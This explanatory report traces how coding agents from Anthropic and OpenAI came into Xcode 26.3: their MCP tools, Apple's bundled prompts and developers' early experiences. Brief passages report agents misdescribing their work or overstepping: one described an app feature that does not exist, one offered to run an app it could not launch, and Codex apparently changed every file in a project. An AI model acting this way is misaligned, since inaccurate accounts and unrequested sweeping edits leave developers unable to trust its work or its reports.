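# How developers have received and used coding agents in Xcode since version 26.3

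## Coding with AI in Xcode before February 2026

Xcode is Apple's application for writing, building, testing and distributing software for Apple devices. Coding agents have been able to work inside it since version 26.3, which reached developers as a release candidate (a probable final version) in February 2026. A coding agent is a language model that works on a programming task by repeatedly reading and editing files, running tools and checking the results. Apple began with two agents, Claude Agent from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI. By then, some developers of software for Apple devices had already been using coding agents for most of a year. They ran them alongside Xcode because Xcode itself offered only a chat assistant.

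### The agent's loop

Suppose a developer types one sentence asking an agent to show a list of activities on a screen. The agent edits the screen's source file, adding a `ForEach`, which repeats a piece of interface for every item in a collection. Then it builds the app. The compiler reports an error because `ForEach` has to tell the items apart, and the activity type lacks the `Identifiable` declaration that makes this possible. The agent reads the error, finds the file that defines the type, adds the declaration and builds again. This time the build succeeds, and the agent moves on to the tests without further instructions from the developer.

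The model itself only produces text. The harness, which is the software around the model, gives it instructions and tools and carries out its actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's stand-alone agent, pairs Claude models with a harness that runs in a terminal. A harness can also use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, to call tools that another program offers.

Developers also steer agents with written guidance. An instruction file in the project, usually AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, holds standing rules, such as which command builds the app. A skill is a folder of guidance on one kind of task, which the agent loads when needed. OpenAI's *Build for iOS and macOS* lists refactoring an interface and adopting Apple's newer design patterns among the uses for skills.

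### Why apps are harder than text files

An agent needs little more than text files and a terminal to work on a server script, but an app for Apple's devices has more parts, several of which are kept in Xcode, outside the source code.

The project file is the most notorious. It records which files belong to the project, which product (or "target") each one helps to build, and with what settings. Thomas Ricouard explained in *A few tips for questions people keep asking me* (February 2025) that when a developer adds a file in Xcode, Xcode creates the file and also enters it in the project file, while another editor only creates the file. A newcomer using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, complained about this problem on its forum in *Cursor AI & Xcode NOT Auto Updating (Answer please !)*. The new files were on the disk, but Xcode did not include them, and the build failed.

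Xcode 16 had introduced a remedy in 2024 called "buildable folders", whose contents Xcode compiles without a separate entry for each file. Ricouard advised readers to switch to these folders, or to move code into Swift packages if they could not switch an old project. The toolmaker Tuist added support for the folders to its project generator in August 2025. Its *Support for buildable folders in generated projects* (2025) gives automated agents as one of the reasons.

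Building the app is the next obstacle. The command-line program xcodebuild needs a destination to build for and the name of a scheme, which is a saved set of instructions for a build. The destination is often the simulator, a program that runs iPhone and iPad apps on a Mac. Sentry's *Do you need an MCP to build your native app?*, from early 2026, shows a typical false start. The agent asked for a scheme called "Hacker News", which did not exist in the project. It listed the schemes, found "HackerNews", and tried again with a simulator that was not on the machine. Only the third command had both right. In about half of the trials with plain terminal commands, the agent produced a log that was too long for its limits, and these logs were typically around 1.2 MB. An agent that then reads only the last lines can miss warnings further up, even if the build succeeded.

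Developers build app interfaces with SwiftUI, Apple's newer framework, or with the older UIKit (AppKit on the Mac), and many established apps contain both. To check a SwiftUI screen, a developer can look at a preview, a picture that Xcode renders without launching the whole app. An agent in a terminal could not see these previews. With the right tools, it could get a screenshot from the simulator, but only after building, installing and launching the app.

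Running an app on a physical device also requires code signing, a digital signature that ties the app to a registered developer. XcodeBuildMCP, a popular set of build tools for agents, requires the developer to set up signing in Xcode before an agent can use its tools for physical devices, according to its documentation.

The programming language also affects how well agents do. *SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that models see less Swift and Objective-C, Apple's newer and older languages, in training than Python or JavaScript. The paper tested agents on 50 features that engineers at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu had built. Agents received the product description, a code base of about 500,000 lines and, in most cases, a visual design. With the models of late 2025, the best combinations of model and harness completed six of the 50. The success rate was 18%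 for changes to one or two files and 2% for changes to seven or more. The harness made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.5 completed six tasks in Cursor, four in Claude Code and one in OpenCode, an open-source agent.

That 12% is a rough measure because the tests inspect the text of the change without compiling it. Code that does not build could pass, and a working feature written in an unexpected form could fail. Missing feature flags, which let a company turn on a new feature for some users first, accounted for 54% of the failures. Using these flags is more a company convention than a matter of knowing Swift, and one line in an instruction file could have told the agents to do it. On small, well-defined jobs, such as fixing tests or adding a cache, Sentry's agents succeeded in more than 99% of 1,350 trials. So by the turn of the year, agents could handle contained tasks in an app but did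 worse in a large company's code base.

### The chat assistant in Xcode 26

Xcode 16 could complete a line of code with a model that ran on the developer's Mac, but according to the course *Agentic Coding with Xcode*, it worked only with models Apple supplied. In June 2024 Apple also promised Swift Assist, an assistant for coding tasks that would use a model in the cloud. Apple still had not released it a year later, when, according to 9to5Mac's *Beyond ChatGPT* (2025), the company presented an "expanded" version of the idea. The reporter for MacStories (2025), who had seen both demonstrations, thought the second hardly resembled the first.

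Apple (2025) announced the result on 9 June as part of Xcode 26. Developers could use ChatGPT without an account up to a limit, connect other companies' models with an API key (a paid access code), or run a model on their own Mac. *What's new in Xcode 26* (Block and Miles, 2025) demonstrated it on a sample app about landmarks. Eliza Block asked where a screen was implemented, and the assistant answered with links to the files. She then asked it to add ratings to collections of landmarks, typing @ to point to the code she meant, and in the next message asked it to show the rating on screen. Finally, she had it extend the scale to eleven stars. Xcode applied the changes to several files at once and saved a snapshot before each, so she could step back through the history and undo any of them. A smaller menu, Coding Tools, did quick jobs on selected code.

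In the same session, Xcode displayed the `ForEach` error described above with an option to generate a fix. Block chose it, and the model added the missing declaration in the right file. An agent would have made the same repair, but here a person had to start it and then rebuild the app to find out whether it had worked. The model could request more of the project's files from Xcode while answering, but it could not run anything. Anthropic later described Claude's role in this version as limited to "individual, turn-by-turn requests".

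The blog post *Xcode 26 Announced* (2025) collected first reactions, which depended a good deal on what people had used before. Steve Troughton-Smith, a long-standing developer for Apple's platforms, called the integration "incredible, and surprisingly deep". At his request, it added attached images to the list in his small private app for browsing his old social media posts, a chore he had never got round to. Max Seelemann tried the assistant on production code for two days and was less happy. It could not commit changes to version control because it had no command-line access, ChatGPT deleted code instead of fixing it, and Claude soon hit usage limits on all but trivial requests. Ricouard said that Cursor together with Claude Code was still "so much better than anything else".

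In *Issue 716* of the newsletter iOS Dev Weekly, its editor, Dave Verwer (2025), wrote on 27 June that the assistant was ahead of his expectations but still behind the leading edge. He had not expected a chat interface that year, automatic selection of context from several files, or a choice of other companies' models. But he objected that the field had moved on to agents in the few months since Claude Code first appeared. With a chat, the developer has to run the build and explain any failure to the model. Verwer quoted another developer, Christopher Trott, who had used Claude Code to rewrite a twelve-year-old Objective-C app and put the agent's ability to read the build output and fix its own syntax errors at the top of his list. Verwer did not fault Apple for being a few months late, but he worried about its habit of releasing major features once a year and asked whether the assistant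 would improve during the life of Xcode 26 or have to wait for Xcode 27.

The assistant improved somewhat with a late beta at the end of August, which made GPT-5 the default and let subscribers use their Claude accounts. In *Issue 724*, Verwer (2025) gave both models a few simple tasks and preferred Claude because it updated the affected tests and added new ones without being asked, though he called his experience anecdotal. The assistant still could not run the build or the tests, which was his main point. Apple's summary of the September release, as quoted in *Xcode 26* (2025), does not mention either among the assistant's abilities.

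### Cursor and Claude Code beside Xcode

Developers who wanted more had started trying other tools well before June 2025. One early product, Alex, put a chat sidebar next to Xcode and, according to Y Combinator's *Alex Sidebar*, read what was in Xcode's window through the Mac's accessibility features. Ricouard instead did much of his editing in Cursor. In November 2024, *How to Use Cursor for iOS Development* quoted him as saying that Cursor had greatly sped up his work on Ice Cubes, his open-source client for the social network Mastodon.

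SweetPad, an extension for Cursor, used Apple's command-line tools to let the developer build and run the app without switching windows. Code completion worked only after SweetPad had generated a configuration file for the project. Builds from the command line were slower than builds in Xcode, and Ricouard had no fix for this. He found that the AI did better in an existing project, whose structure and style it could follow, than when it had to set up a new one.

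Uber's code base has millions of lines, and its size was one reason to leave Xcode. In a HackerNoon article published by December 2025, an Uber engineer said that Cursor indexed the code better than Xcode did. He limited the index to the folders he was working on and wrote AGENTS.md files, one at the root and others in subfolders, that described the architecture, the style rules and how to run tests. He also used two sets of MCP tools. One let the agent build the app and read the compiler's errors, and the other let it operate the simulator and take screenshots.

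He used the build tools in XcodeBuildMCP, which Cameron Cooke had released in the spring. Cooke writes in *XcodeBuild MCP* that he had grown frustrated watching agents issue outdated or wrong commands. Sentry, which later acquired the project, tested it in the 1,350 trials and expected it to win easily. An agent with only a terminal and no guidance took a median of 185 seconds per task. An agent with XcodeBuildMCP took 133 seconds. An agent with a short AGENTS.md that gave the exact project, scheme and simulator took 123 seconds and used about half the tokens (the units of text in which providers measure use). The result is fairly credible, at least for tasks in which the agent never has to look at the running app, because Sentry the company published it even though it was unfavorable to its own product.

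Claude Code required fewer changes to a developer's setup, because it ran in a terminal alongside Xcode. In kean.blog's *Claude Code Experience*, a developer of the WordPress apps for iOS describes a week of serious use in mid-2025. He had it rewrite an old Objective-C screen in SwiftUI, then build new screens for activity logs and backups. Its first code for the new screens didn't follow the team's conventions. He improved the project's CLAUDE.md, had the agent generate the code again, and got much better results. Prompts produced about 90% of the final changes. He submitted 4,263 added lines that week, compared with his usual one or two thousand, and estimated a gain of at least twofold on common tasks. Lines of code are a poor measure of that gain, and he conceded that nobody can measure overall productivity. He also reported that the agent described a collaborative editing feature the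 app does not have and took 25 minutes to rename one class across 41 files.

Agents could write a larger share of a new app. Willison (2025), in *I Shipped a macOS App Built Entirely by Claude Code*, reports that Indragie Karunaratne, a Mac developer since 2008, estimated he had written fewer than 1,000 of his new app's 20,000 lines by hand. Teams with an existing product took longer to find agents useful. Dan Federman (2026), in *How We Claudified Our iOS App Without Wrecking Our Codebase*, recalls that Swift developers at his company, Tolan, at first got less from these tools than colleagues who wrote TypeScript for the servers. He credits the improvement in the second half of 2025 to skills, subagents (helper agents that take on part of a task) and the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Over the six months to March 2026, Claude contributed more code to the iOS app than any single engineer.

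On 3 February 2026, Apple announced Xcode 26.3 with agents built in, rather than waiting for Xcode 27 to add them (AppleInsider, *Boost your vibe coding with AI agents in Apple's new Xcode 26.3*).

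## What Xcode 26.3 let agents do

Xcode's 2025 chat assistant could change a project's code but could not build it. Apple removed that limit in Xcode 26.3 by bringing in two agents that already worked in a loop and giving them tools that act directly on the open project.

Apple's announcement of 3 February, *Xcode 26.3 unlocks the power of agentic coding* (2026), says that an agent can search Apple's documentation, explore the project's files, update its settings, build it, fix errors and check the result in previews. Apple worked directly with Anthropic and OpenAI to configure their agents for Xcode, according to MacRumors' *Xcode 26.3 Lets AI Agents From Anthropic and OpenAI Build Apps Autonomously* (2026). Anthropic says its Claude Agent runs on the same harness as Claude Code, including subagents, background tasks and plugins.

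The agent appears in Xcode's sidebar and produces a running transcript of its actions. A developer can click a code snippet in the transcript to jump to that change in the file, according to MacStories' *Apple’s Xcode 26.3 Release Candidate Adds Agentic Coding Tools for Developers*. Xcode also makes its tools available through MCP, so other companies' agents can use them. Agents outside Xcode connect through a small program called mcpbridge. Rui Carmo, quoted in Tsai's (2026) collection of reactions, *Xcode 26.3*, called the use of MCP "unusually open for Apple".

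In a comment that Tsai also quotes, John Gruber pointed out that Apple "saw the need to release this now, not at WWDC in June", its annual developer conference, and sent out the press release before the finished version was ready. Jason Anthony Guy presumed that Apple wanted some of the excitement around Cursor and Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. That is a guess, since the announcement gives no reason for the date, but it fits Verwer's complaint the previous summer that the field was moving faster than Apple's yearly schedule. The finished version took about four more weeks. Apple issued a second release candidate on 20 February, which added a permissions system, and released the final version by 2 March.

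Xcode 26.3 ran on the previous version of macOS, but without the agent features. In the Apple forum thread *Does Xcode 26.3's official MCP Server require Apple Silicon?*, a developer reported that mcpbridge crashed on an Intel Mac with macOS 15.7.4. An Apple product manager replied that the agent features need macOS 26.2 or later.

### Files, builds and tests

On 4 February, the GitHub user keith published the list of tools that Xcode sends to an agent (*Xcode 26.3.0 RC 1 MCP tools/list response*, 2026). The first release candidate had 20. Each entry gives the tool's name, a description for the model, its arguments and the form of its reply. Some descriptions include basic reminders. The one for searching text has a warning in capitals that the tool will fail without a search pattern.

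An agent starts by requesting a list of the open windows. The list includes an identifier for each workspace tab, and the agent passes the relevant identifier to nearly every other tool to specify the project.

Nine of the tools let an agent list, find, search, read, create, edit, move and delete files, and make folders. It could do all of this in a terminal too, but Xcode's tools work on the project as it appears in Xcode's navigator. When an agent creates a file with `XcodeWrite`, Xcode also adds it to the project, which avoids the problem the newcomer on Cursor's forum had. Deleting a file removes it from the project and, by default, moves it to the Trash. The reading tool returns up to 600 numbered lines at a time unless the agent asks for a different range. The editing tool replaces one exact passage with another, so the agent does not have to rewrite a long file to change a line.

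To build the app, the agent calls `BuildProject` and specifies only the tab. Xcode uses the active scheme, as Artem Novichkov explains in *xcode tools docs*, his reference to the tools. The agent therefore cannot invent a scheme or pick a missing simulator, as the agent in Sentry's example did. The tool returns the build result and any errors, each with a type, a message and, where applicable, a file path and line number. For the missing `Identifiable` declaration described earlier, the agent would get the compiler's error message and the location of the faulty `ForEach`, so it could go straight to that line.

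Vaughan (2026), in *Xcode 27 and Codex CLI*, considers this structure the critical advantage over running xcodebuild in a terminal. The terminal command produces free text, so the model has to work out which parts are errors and where they belong. A short list of errors also avoids the overlong logs described earlier and uses fewer tokens. Vaughan gives no measurements, but Sentry's trials of another set of build tools suggest a real but moderate benefit.

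When the list of errors is not enough, the agent can request the build log and filter it by severity, file or wording. `GetBuildLog` returns only entries with errors unless the agent asks for warnings too, so an agent can miss a warning in a successful build. It returns at most 100 issues, but also gives the path to the full log. Another tool returns the issues the compiler currently finds in a single file. A third lists the issues in Xcode's Issue navigator, including problems with downloading packages, which are bundles of reusable code. This list labels an issue "stale" if the code has changed since the last build and Xcode has not yet determined whether the change fixed it. Without that label, an agent might try to fix the same error twice.

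Three tools handle tests. One lists the tests in the active test plan, with each test's file and line if Xcode has them. Another runs all the tests, and the third runs a selection, so an agent that has changed the login code can run only the login tests. The two that run tests return the number that passed, failed and were skipped, followed by the state of each test, with failures first and a limit of 100 results.

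According to the list that keith published, the format for these results in the first release candidate had no field for the reason a test failed. An agent could learn that a test had failed but would have to look elsewhere to find out why. Apple seems to have added such a field soon afterward, but a developer reported in *Xcode 26.3 MCP xcode-tools*, a post on Apple's forum, that both test-running tools failed every time because their replies lacked the list of errors that Xcode's specification required for each test.

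### Previews, snippets and documentation

`RenderPreview` let agents see Xcode previews, which a terminal could not show them. The agent specifies a source file and, if the file defines several previews, which one to render. Xcode builds the preview and returns the location of an image, which the model can inspect. If a label is cut off or two buttons overlap, the agent can correct the code and render the preview again. Anthropic describes this as particularly useful for SwiftUI, where the visual result matters most. Developers who stay in Claude Code can also capture previews over MCP.

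The agent can use `ExecuteSnippet` to check logic that has no visible result. The agent writes a few lines of Swift and names a source file. Xcode builds and runs the lines as if they were part of that file, so they can use even declarations that are private to it, and returns whatever they print. The example in Novichkov's reference creates a user named "Test" and prints it. An agent could check a date calculation the same way, without launching the app or writing a permanent test.

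`DocumentationSearch` covers Apple's developer documentation and, according to Cursor, the transcripts of its conference sessions. It searches by meaning, so a query does not have to contain the exact name of a function, and the agent can restrict the search to particular frameworks. It returns the text of the matching documents and a score for how well each one matches. The tool is more valuable on Apple's platforms than it might be elsewhere because Apple changes its frameworks every summer, and a model trained before the change will tend to write code for the older version.

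### What the tools left out

An agent could build an app with these tools, but none of the 20 could launch it, operate the simulator, read the app's console output or control the debugger. An agent could not tell from a preview that a button led to the wrong screen or that the app crashed at launch. It could catch such faults with automated interface tests, but only if the project had them or the agent wrote them.

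In *What's New in Xcode 27 MCP Bridge*, Lemeden (2026) describes the workarounds he used before Apple filled most of these gaps in June. He used simctl, Apple's command-line program for controlling the simulator, to run the app and try it out. He also had to switch windows and copy log messages by hand, which he says adds up when it happens dozens of times in a session.

It is less clear whether agents could change project settings. Apple's announcement says they can, but the list of tools from the first release candidate has none for changing build settings or switching schemes. An agent could presumably edit the project file and other underlying files as text, but that is clumsy, and Lemeden notes that agents should use the dedicated tools in Xcode 27 instead of editing the project file directly. However, a developer who asked on Apple's forum, in *Xcode MCP*, had found no tool in Xcode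 27 for adding a Swift package to a project, removing one or changing its version.

### Apple's weather demonstration

Apple's promotional video *Meet agentic coding in Xcode* shows how an agent combines the tools. Ken, who leads the Xcode team, demonstrates with Landmarks, a sample app about places such as national parks and mountain ranges. He wants the app to show the current weather at each place. He has already set up his Anthropic account, so he only has to download Claude Agent and start a conversation.

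In about a sentence, Ken asks for weather data from WeatherKit, Apple's weather service, and a seven-day forecast in Liquid Glass, the translucent style that Apple introduced in 2025. The agent divides the job into smaller steps and searches the project for where the changes belong. Then it looks up Liquid Glass in the documentation, because he mentioned it, and gets code samples that use the current version of Apple's frameworks.

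Next the agent adds an entitlement, a declaration that lets the app use a restricted service, in this case WeatherKit. A newcomer could easily miss this step, since the weather code might look complete without it. The agent writes a class that fetches the weather, a view for the current conditions and an overlay for the forecast. When it builds the project, the build fails, so it retrieves the list of errors, corrects the code and finishes with a summary of its changes. Ken opens the new weather view himself and taps it to bring up the forecast.

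He said the agent created three files with more than 400 lines of code in minutes, work that would have taken him hours. The video clearly shows how the agent differs from the chat assistant, and Apple deserves credit for leaving in the failed build.

The recording is weak evidence of how well agents work, though, because Apple chose the task and the app and edited the footage. It does not show what the errors were, how many builds the agent needed or whether earlier recordings went worse. The agent does not run a test or capture a preview in the steps Ken describes. The estimate of hours is his own, and he calls the result a "first draft" to review and refine. A tidy sample app is much easier to extend than the half-million-line code base in *SWE-Bench Mobile*.

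The short prompt may also mislead newcomers. Verwer (2026), in *Issue 743*, noticed the same thing in a separate code-along session Apple held that week, where the presenters kept recommending detailed prompts but used short ones themselves.

### The instructions and guides inside Xcode

Apple also shipped written guidance for the models with Xcode, in a folder deep inside the application. Novichkov found the files there and published them in a repository called *xcode 26 system prompts*.

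Many of them serve the chat assistant and the smaller coding tools, with separate prompts for explaining code, generating a preview or naming a conversation. Two are for the agents. One adds Apple's instructions on Xcode's tools, documentation search and code style to an agent's existing instructions. The other describes the project's structure and files, so the agent has some idea of the app before it starts exploring.

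Novichkov drew up a list of Apple's preferences from the whole collection. Models should favor Apple's frameworks and avoid recommending outside packages unless the project already uses them. They should not suggest iPhone-only functions for a Mac app. They should write new tests with Swift Testing, the newer of Apple's two testing frameworks. The list does not separate rules for agents from rules for the chat assistant. One rule requires a model to return the whole file whenever it edits, which can hardly apply to agents, since they have a tool for replacing a single passage.

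The instruction that attracted the most attention was to avoid Combine, a framework Apple introduced in 2019 for handling values that arrive over time, such as keystrokes or replies from a server. Apple tells agents to use async and await instead, which are newer Swift features for work that has to wait for a result. "Combine is officially dead," Novichkov wrote in a post that Tsai quotes, though he added that Apple had not officially deprecated it. SwiftLee Weekly's *Issue 310* was calmer, saying that developers can still use Combine but that the newsletter's author was moving away from it as much as possible.

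Apple had not deprecated Combine. Deprecation is a public notice that developers should stop using something, and the compiler normally warns about code that ignores it. But the instruction could speed up Combine's decline, because it affects the code that agents write by default. An agent might also introduce async and await into an app built around Combine, leaving the developer with two styles to maintain. A team that wants to prevent this can say so in its instruction file.

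The repository also contains 20 guides to particular technologies. Four explain Liquid Glass, one each for SwiftUI, UIKit, AppKit and widgets. Others cover Apple's on-device language model, 3D charts, alarms, in-app purchases and recent changes to Swift. Most of this was new in 2025, so models' training data contained few examples of it.

Christian Tietze, a Mac developer, thought people should also read Xcode 26's Markdown summaries for LLMs. *Xcode 26 LLM Markdown Summaries Are Actually Useful for Humans* gives the example of `InlineArray`, a Swift collection whose size never changes. The summary recommends it for speed-critical code with a fixed number of items, and advises against it for collections that grow or that the program often copies. Tietze could not find this advice in the ordinary documentation. An experienced Swift developer would normally have to look up the feature's original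 proposal to learn what it was for. Tietze also learned from the summaries that Apple had a framework called Visual Intelligence.

He guessed that a language model had written the guides because their tone was inconsistent, and he hoped that someone had at least checked them for mistakes. Inconsistent tone is weak evidence, since several human writers could also produce it. But checking matters whoever wrote the guides, because an agent that relies on a faulty one could repeat the mistake in many apps.

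Saagar Jha saw the same material as an insult to developers. In a post that Tsai quotes, he wrote that Apple had evidently been able to write documentation and add meaningful integrations to Xcode all along, but had done so only "to help AI models instead of you". Tietze's example supports the complaint about documentation, since Apple had a clear explanation of when to use `InlineArray` and put it where agents would find it but most developers would not. Jha's claim about Apple's motives is harder to judge, because Apple may have found short guides easier to produce than full documentation, especially if Tietze was right about how it made them.

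## The first week of hands-on reports, 3 to 9 February 2026

Developers began posting their own results within hours of Apple's announcement. Matt Birchler, who writes the blog Birchtree, tried the new agent mode on 3 February and made a very simple app with sound effects and haptics (small vibrations in response to touch). He writes in *Xcode gets agentic coding* (2026) that it took him "no time", but he does not say which agent he used. He thought Xcode's previous assistant was far behind Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The new one seemed more capable to him, but he doubted it would match Claude Code.

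His two-paragraph post gives a first impression and no measurements, and he said he needed more time to see how the agent handled serious work. Anthropic's agent in Xcode runs on the same harness as Claude Code, so if Claude does worse in Xcode, the likely causes are outside the harness, such as the tools that Xcode adds, or the skills and settings that a developer has built up in the terminal and not yet copied over.

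### Small apps from short prompts

AppleInsider published a fuller account by a tester who knew some C#, the language used with the Unity game engine, but had never made a native app in Swift. The tester chose to make a Pomodoro timer, which alternates blocks of work with breaks, as a project that might take a beginner a few hours. The tester asked Codex for it in a few sentences and accepted two additions that the agent proposed. Just under two minutes after the prompt, the timer was running in the simulator. It had settings for the length of work and breaks, the number of sessions and the alerts, and it also ran on the tester's iPhone.

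A timer is a very easy task for a coding agent because it needs no server, user accounts or existing code. AppleInsider also judged the app only by using it. The article does not mention whether the alerts sounded when the phone was locked. A simple timer can easily fail then because iOS suspends apps in the background.

The article is probably wrong that agents could take screenshots of the app in the simulator, because the tools in the first release candidate could only capture previews. A user in the Hacker News discussion of the release wrote the same day that the agent did not interact with the simulator and that XcodeBuildMCP was still needed for that. Another user reported that the agent kept offering to run the app after building it. When the user accepted, the agent replied that it could not, tried to build again from the command line and got stuck.

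Macworld's *I built a Flappy Bird clone in minutes* (2026) appeared on 13 February, a few days after the others, and describes a similar test that went less smoothly. The writer, Mahmoud Itani, had taken courses in Swift but never managed to ship an app. In a one-line prompt, he asked Codex for a basic version of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player taps to keep a bird in the air, and specified SwiftUI. Codex wrote the code within a couple of minutes, but the first build failed because of an error in the code. Itani clicked on the error and chose the option to generate a fix, and Codex corrected it within seconds.

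Itani was pleased, and three minutes is quick for a playable game. But Codex had a tool for building the project and could have used it to find the error before handing over the code. Itani does not explain why it didn't. A beginner who did not know about the fix button might have stopped at the error.

The most substantial app of the week was a manager for sewing patterns. According to Trend Hunter's *Apple Xcode 26.3 Enables Voice-Driven, Agentic App Building* (6 February 2026), a developer built it in under two days, dictating many of the instructions. It keeps track of paper and digital patterns with photographs and NFC tags, which a phone reads at close range. It also straightens and crops pictures of pattern envelopes and extracts the vendor's name and pattern number. The agent consulted Apple's documentation to use new machine-learning features and ran the builds inside Xcode.

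However, the developer started from an existing app for managing filament (probably the plastic that 3D printers use), which presumably already had screens for listing and photographing items. This fits Ricouard's finding that the AI in Cursor did better when it had an existing project's structure to follow. Trend Hunter's article is second-hand and partly AI-written, so it is better evidence of what the app does than of how much work the agent saved.

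### Xcode as a place to start

Jordan Morgan, an iOS developer who already enjoyed using agents in the terminal, focused on what it was like to work in Xcode. In *Agentic Coding in Xcode 26.3 with Claude Code and Codex* (2026), he calls the experience "pretty nice". His main example is a small convenience in editing prompts. He had never found a comfortable way to delete a long passage from a prompt in the terminal, but in Xcode he could select it all with Command-A and press delete, because the prompt box is an ordinary Mac text field.

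Morgan also preferred its look to OpenAI's Codex app for the Mac, which had come out the day before Xcode 26.3. OpenAI built that app with Electron, a system for making desktop programs from web technology, and he felt it was less like a Mac app. One Hacker News user, however, complained that Xcode's AI features made no sense in the left sidebar, where the other tools are for managing the project.

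Morgan recommended Xcode as "a wonderful place to start" for people who had come late to Claude Code or Codex. He was less enthusiastic about adding it to an established setup, because it gave him another installation of Codex and another place to maintain his skills and MCP connections. He did not report on any app he had built with it, so his verdict is about the interface more than the code.

The recommendation is sensible for getting started. AppleInsider's tester found the installation almost suspiciously simple, and both that tester and Itani got something running on a phone. Neither had to judge whether the code would be easy to maintain, which is hard for a newcomer to do. Even Paul Haddad, an experienced developer who liked the agent's results on a test project, worried about how soon he began to skim the code.

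### Changes everywhere, terminal commands and a freeze

Steve Troughton-Smith, who had praised the chat assistant the year before, was somewhat alarmed by Codex. In a 3 February post that Tsai quotes, he said it would "happily trundle away for half an hour", changing every file in a project. He expected it to be fun for new projects but refused to use it on any of his existing apps.

He was still impressed. Cult of Mac's *Apple Xcode unleashes AI agents for fast and easy app creation* (2026) quotes other early posts in which he had Codex make a small timeline app in UIKit without writing anything himself, and said a developer could now write a shippable app every evening, or even two a day.

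These reactions are compatible because a new project has no working code for an agent to break. In an app that people already use, the developer has to read and test every changed file again, and half an hour of an agent's edits can take far longer than that to review. Troughton-Smith did not say what he had asked Codex to do, so it is hard to tell whether it went beyond the request or whether the job involved every file. His caution did not last long. By 5 February he had given Codex an old Objective-C game to convert to Swift, the first of a series of larger projects.

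Gui Rambo, another experienced developer for Apple's platforms, spent several hours with the agents on 6 February. He liked many things about the integration, but his biggest frustration by far was that the agents would sometimes "forget" that they were running inside Xcode and use terminal commands for jobs that Xcode's tools could do, even reading a file. Telling them to use Xcode instead usually worked.

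An agent that uses the terminal instead of Xcode's own tools loses their advantages, such as the short list of errors. Agents probably do this because Claude Agent and Codex both began as terminal programs with their own ways of reading files and running commands, and Apple added its instructions about Xcode's tools to those. The agent then has two ways to do many jobs and sometimes picks the older one. The Hacker News user whose agent got stuck had a different problem. Xcode offered the agent no tool for launching the app, so reminding it to use Xcode would not have helped.

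The habit continued in later versions. In the Apple developer forum thread *Xcode 27 Beta 1*, a developer posted the output of an agent that could no longer read a library project's files. In it, the agent concluded that it had been wrong to try to read the files directly and should use Xcode's tools. An Xcode 27 user wrote in another forum thread, *Xcode 27 - you only need one window open*, that Codex seemed to do most of its work from the command line. The user wasn't sure they liked that, but found the productivity gain overwhelming. So the habit may do little harm in a project that builds easily from the terminal.

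On 9 February, Christian Tietze reported that if he typed in a file while it changed on disk, Xcode 26.3 still showed two alerts that blocked each other and then froze. Agents make this older fault more troublesome because they may change files at any moment for half an hour. Before agents, it would have happened mainly when a developer switched branches in version control or had the same file open in another editor. Tietze does not say what had changed his file, so it is unclear whether edits made through Xcode's own agent tools cause the freeze. Still, developers have a reason not to type in a file that an agent may be editing, which makes it harder to work alongside one.

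### SwiftUI or UIKit

The week's liveliest disagreement was over which of Apple's interface frameworks agents handle better. In UIKit, which dates from 2008, the developer creates the parts of a screen and changes them step by step. When the score in a game changes, for instance, the code has to set the new text on the label. In SwiftUI, introduced in 2019, the developer describes how the screen should look for any given score, and the framework updates the screen when the score changes. SwiftUI usually takes less code, which might suit a language model.

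Troughton-Smith, by contrast, wrote in a post on 7 February that Codex in Xcode was "way better" at making great apps with UIKit or AppKit than with SwiftUI. He suggested that this was because the models have more existing code to learn from in the older frameworks, and because interface hierarchies in those frameworks are more rigid and better defined.

Rambo replied the same day that all his attempts to create SwiftUI apps with language models had ended in frustration, while a UIKit app he had been working on for a couple of days was giving "very interesting results". He blamed SwiftUI's syntax in particular, saying that many models misplaced opening and closing braces in complex SwiftUI code. He said they also put too much of the app's business logic (its rules and calculations) into the code for the screen, which he did not see in UIKit.

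Both men know the platforms well and reported what they had seen, but neither had made a controlled comparison. Rambo compared a few days with UIKit in February 2026 to all his past attempts with SwiftUI, using whatever models and tools he had at the time, so part of the difference could simply be that models had improved. Troughton-Smith was not neutral about the frameworks. The anonymous polemic *Just fucking use UIKit* quotes his December 2025 post saying that he had spent a year adding SwiftUI to his apps and years taking it out again. That experience gives him good reason to know SwiftUI's faults, but it may also make him quicker to notice them in an agent's work.

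Jacob Bartlett made a related argument in *2025: The Year SwiftUI Died* (Bartlett, 2025), published in November, before Xcode had agents. He wrote that agents had removed UIKit's two main disadvantages, slow development and long-winded code, because developers no longer typed every line themselves. He added that models had trained on "mountains" of UIKit code and documentation, and he did not expect them to get SwiftUI's newest features, such as its updated text editor, right at the first attempt. His argument is about which framework to choose, his point about training data is an opinion, and he reports no test of agents in either framework.

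UIKit's eleven-year head start makes the training-data explanation plausible, but the age of the code may matter more than the amount. The Mastodon user clarko wrote on 11 February that his earlier complaint about models being bad at SwiftUI was "not entirely accurate". He thought they start from bad approaches because they learned from outdated answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Someone who knows SwiftUI can steer them to a better approach, but he saw the need for that knowledge as the real problem. He wanted Apple to publish and maintain thousands of sample projects. He also blamed some of the trouble on SwiftUI itself. For example, a developer can attach an alert to a button, but not if the button is inside a menu.

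An example from Chris Eidhof, who teaches SwiftUI for a living, supports clarko's point. In the undated *Agentic Coding*, he describes asking Claude Code (not Xcode's agent) to add an inspector, a side panel for details, to an app. The agent built the panel from an `HStack`, which merely places things side by side, instead of using SwiftUI's dedicated inspector feature. It used that feature when he told it to, although he still had to make changes himself. The model was evidently able to use the feature but did not do so by default. In his workshops, students' models similarly animated with a timer instead of SwiftUI's animation system.

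Dataconomy reports that examples of interface code can make up less than one percent of the data used to fine-tune models, even in carefully selected collections. To compensate, the researchers had StarChat-Beta, an older open model, generate a large set of SwiftUI programs. A general lack of interface code could explain why models are worse at interfaces than at other programming, but not why they would be worse at SwiftUI than at UIKit.

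Rambo's point about syntax seems to matter less for an agent than for a chat assistant when the compiler's error messages are useful, because the agent can fix a missing brace after the build fails. But one Hacker News user, listing long-standing complaints about Xcode, wrote that a missing parenthesis in a SwiftUI screen can produce an obscure error about the code being too complex. An agent that takes this message literally might break up a reasonable screen when it only needs to add one character. If this happens often, building and repairing code this way works less well in SwiftUI than in UIKit.

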